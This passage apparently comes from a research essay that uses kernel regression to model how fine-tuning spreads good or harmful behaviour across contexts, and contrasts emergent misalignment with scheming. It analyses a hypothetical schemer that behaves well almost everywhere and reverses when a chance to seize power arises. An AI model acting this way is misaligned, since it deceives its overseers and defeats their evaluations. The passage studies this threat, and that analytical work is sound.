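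The preference for broad solutions applies equally to good and harmful behavior, because the kernel doesn't depend on the labels. In the example with ten contexts, good behavior trained in coding would spread to the other nine as readily as harmful behavior would. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for language models, in which the similarity between examples determines how much training on one response improves or worsens others. The derivation assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays stable, which earlier tests support only for limited periods of fine-tuning.

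Emergent misalignment also differs from scheming. Researchers detect it because the models give bad answers to evaluation questions, which a schemer would answer well. A schemer would have to behave well in nearly every context and reverse when a real opportunity arose, which looks more like a narrow solution. If nine of the ten contexts supply examples of good behavior and the tenth is the opportunity, kernel regression predicts an output of 0.99 in the tenth, on a scale where 1 is fully good behavior. A policy that reversed to $-1$ in the tenth context would need a squared parameter change 33 times as large as a policy that behaved well in all ten.

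That is evidence against scheming only if an opportunity to seize power resembles ordinary training as closely as medicine resembles finance in this example. If the kernel between contexts is 0.1, the predicted output at the opportunity falls to 0.50. One could in principle compute the real similarity from a pretrained model's gradients, given prompts that the model would treat as genuine opportunities.
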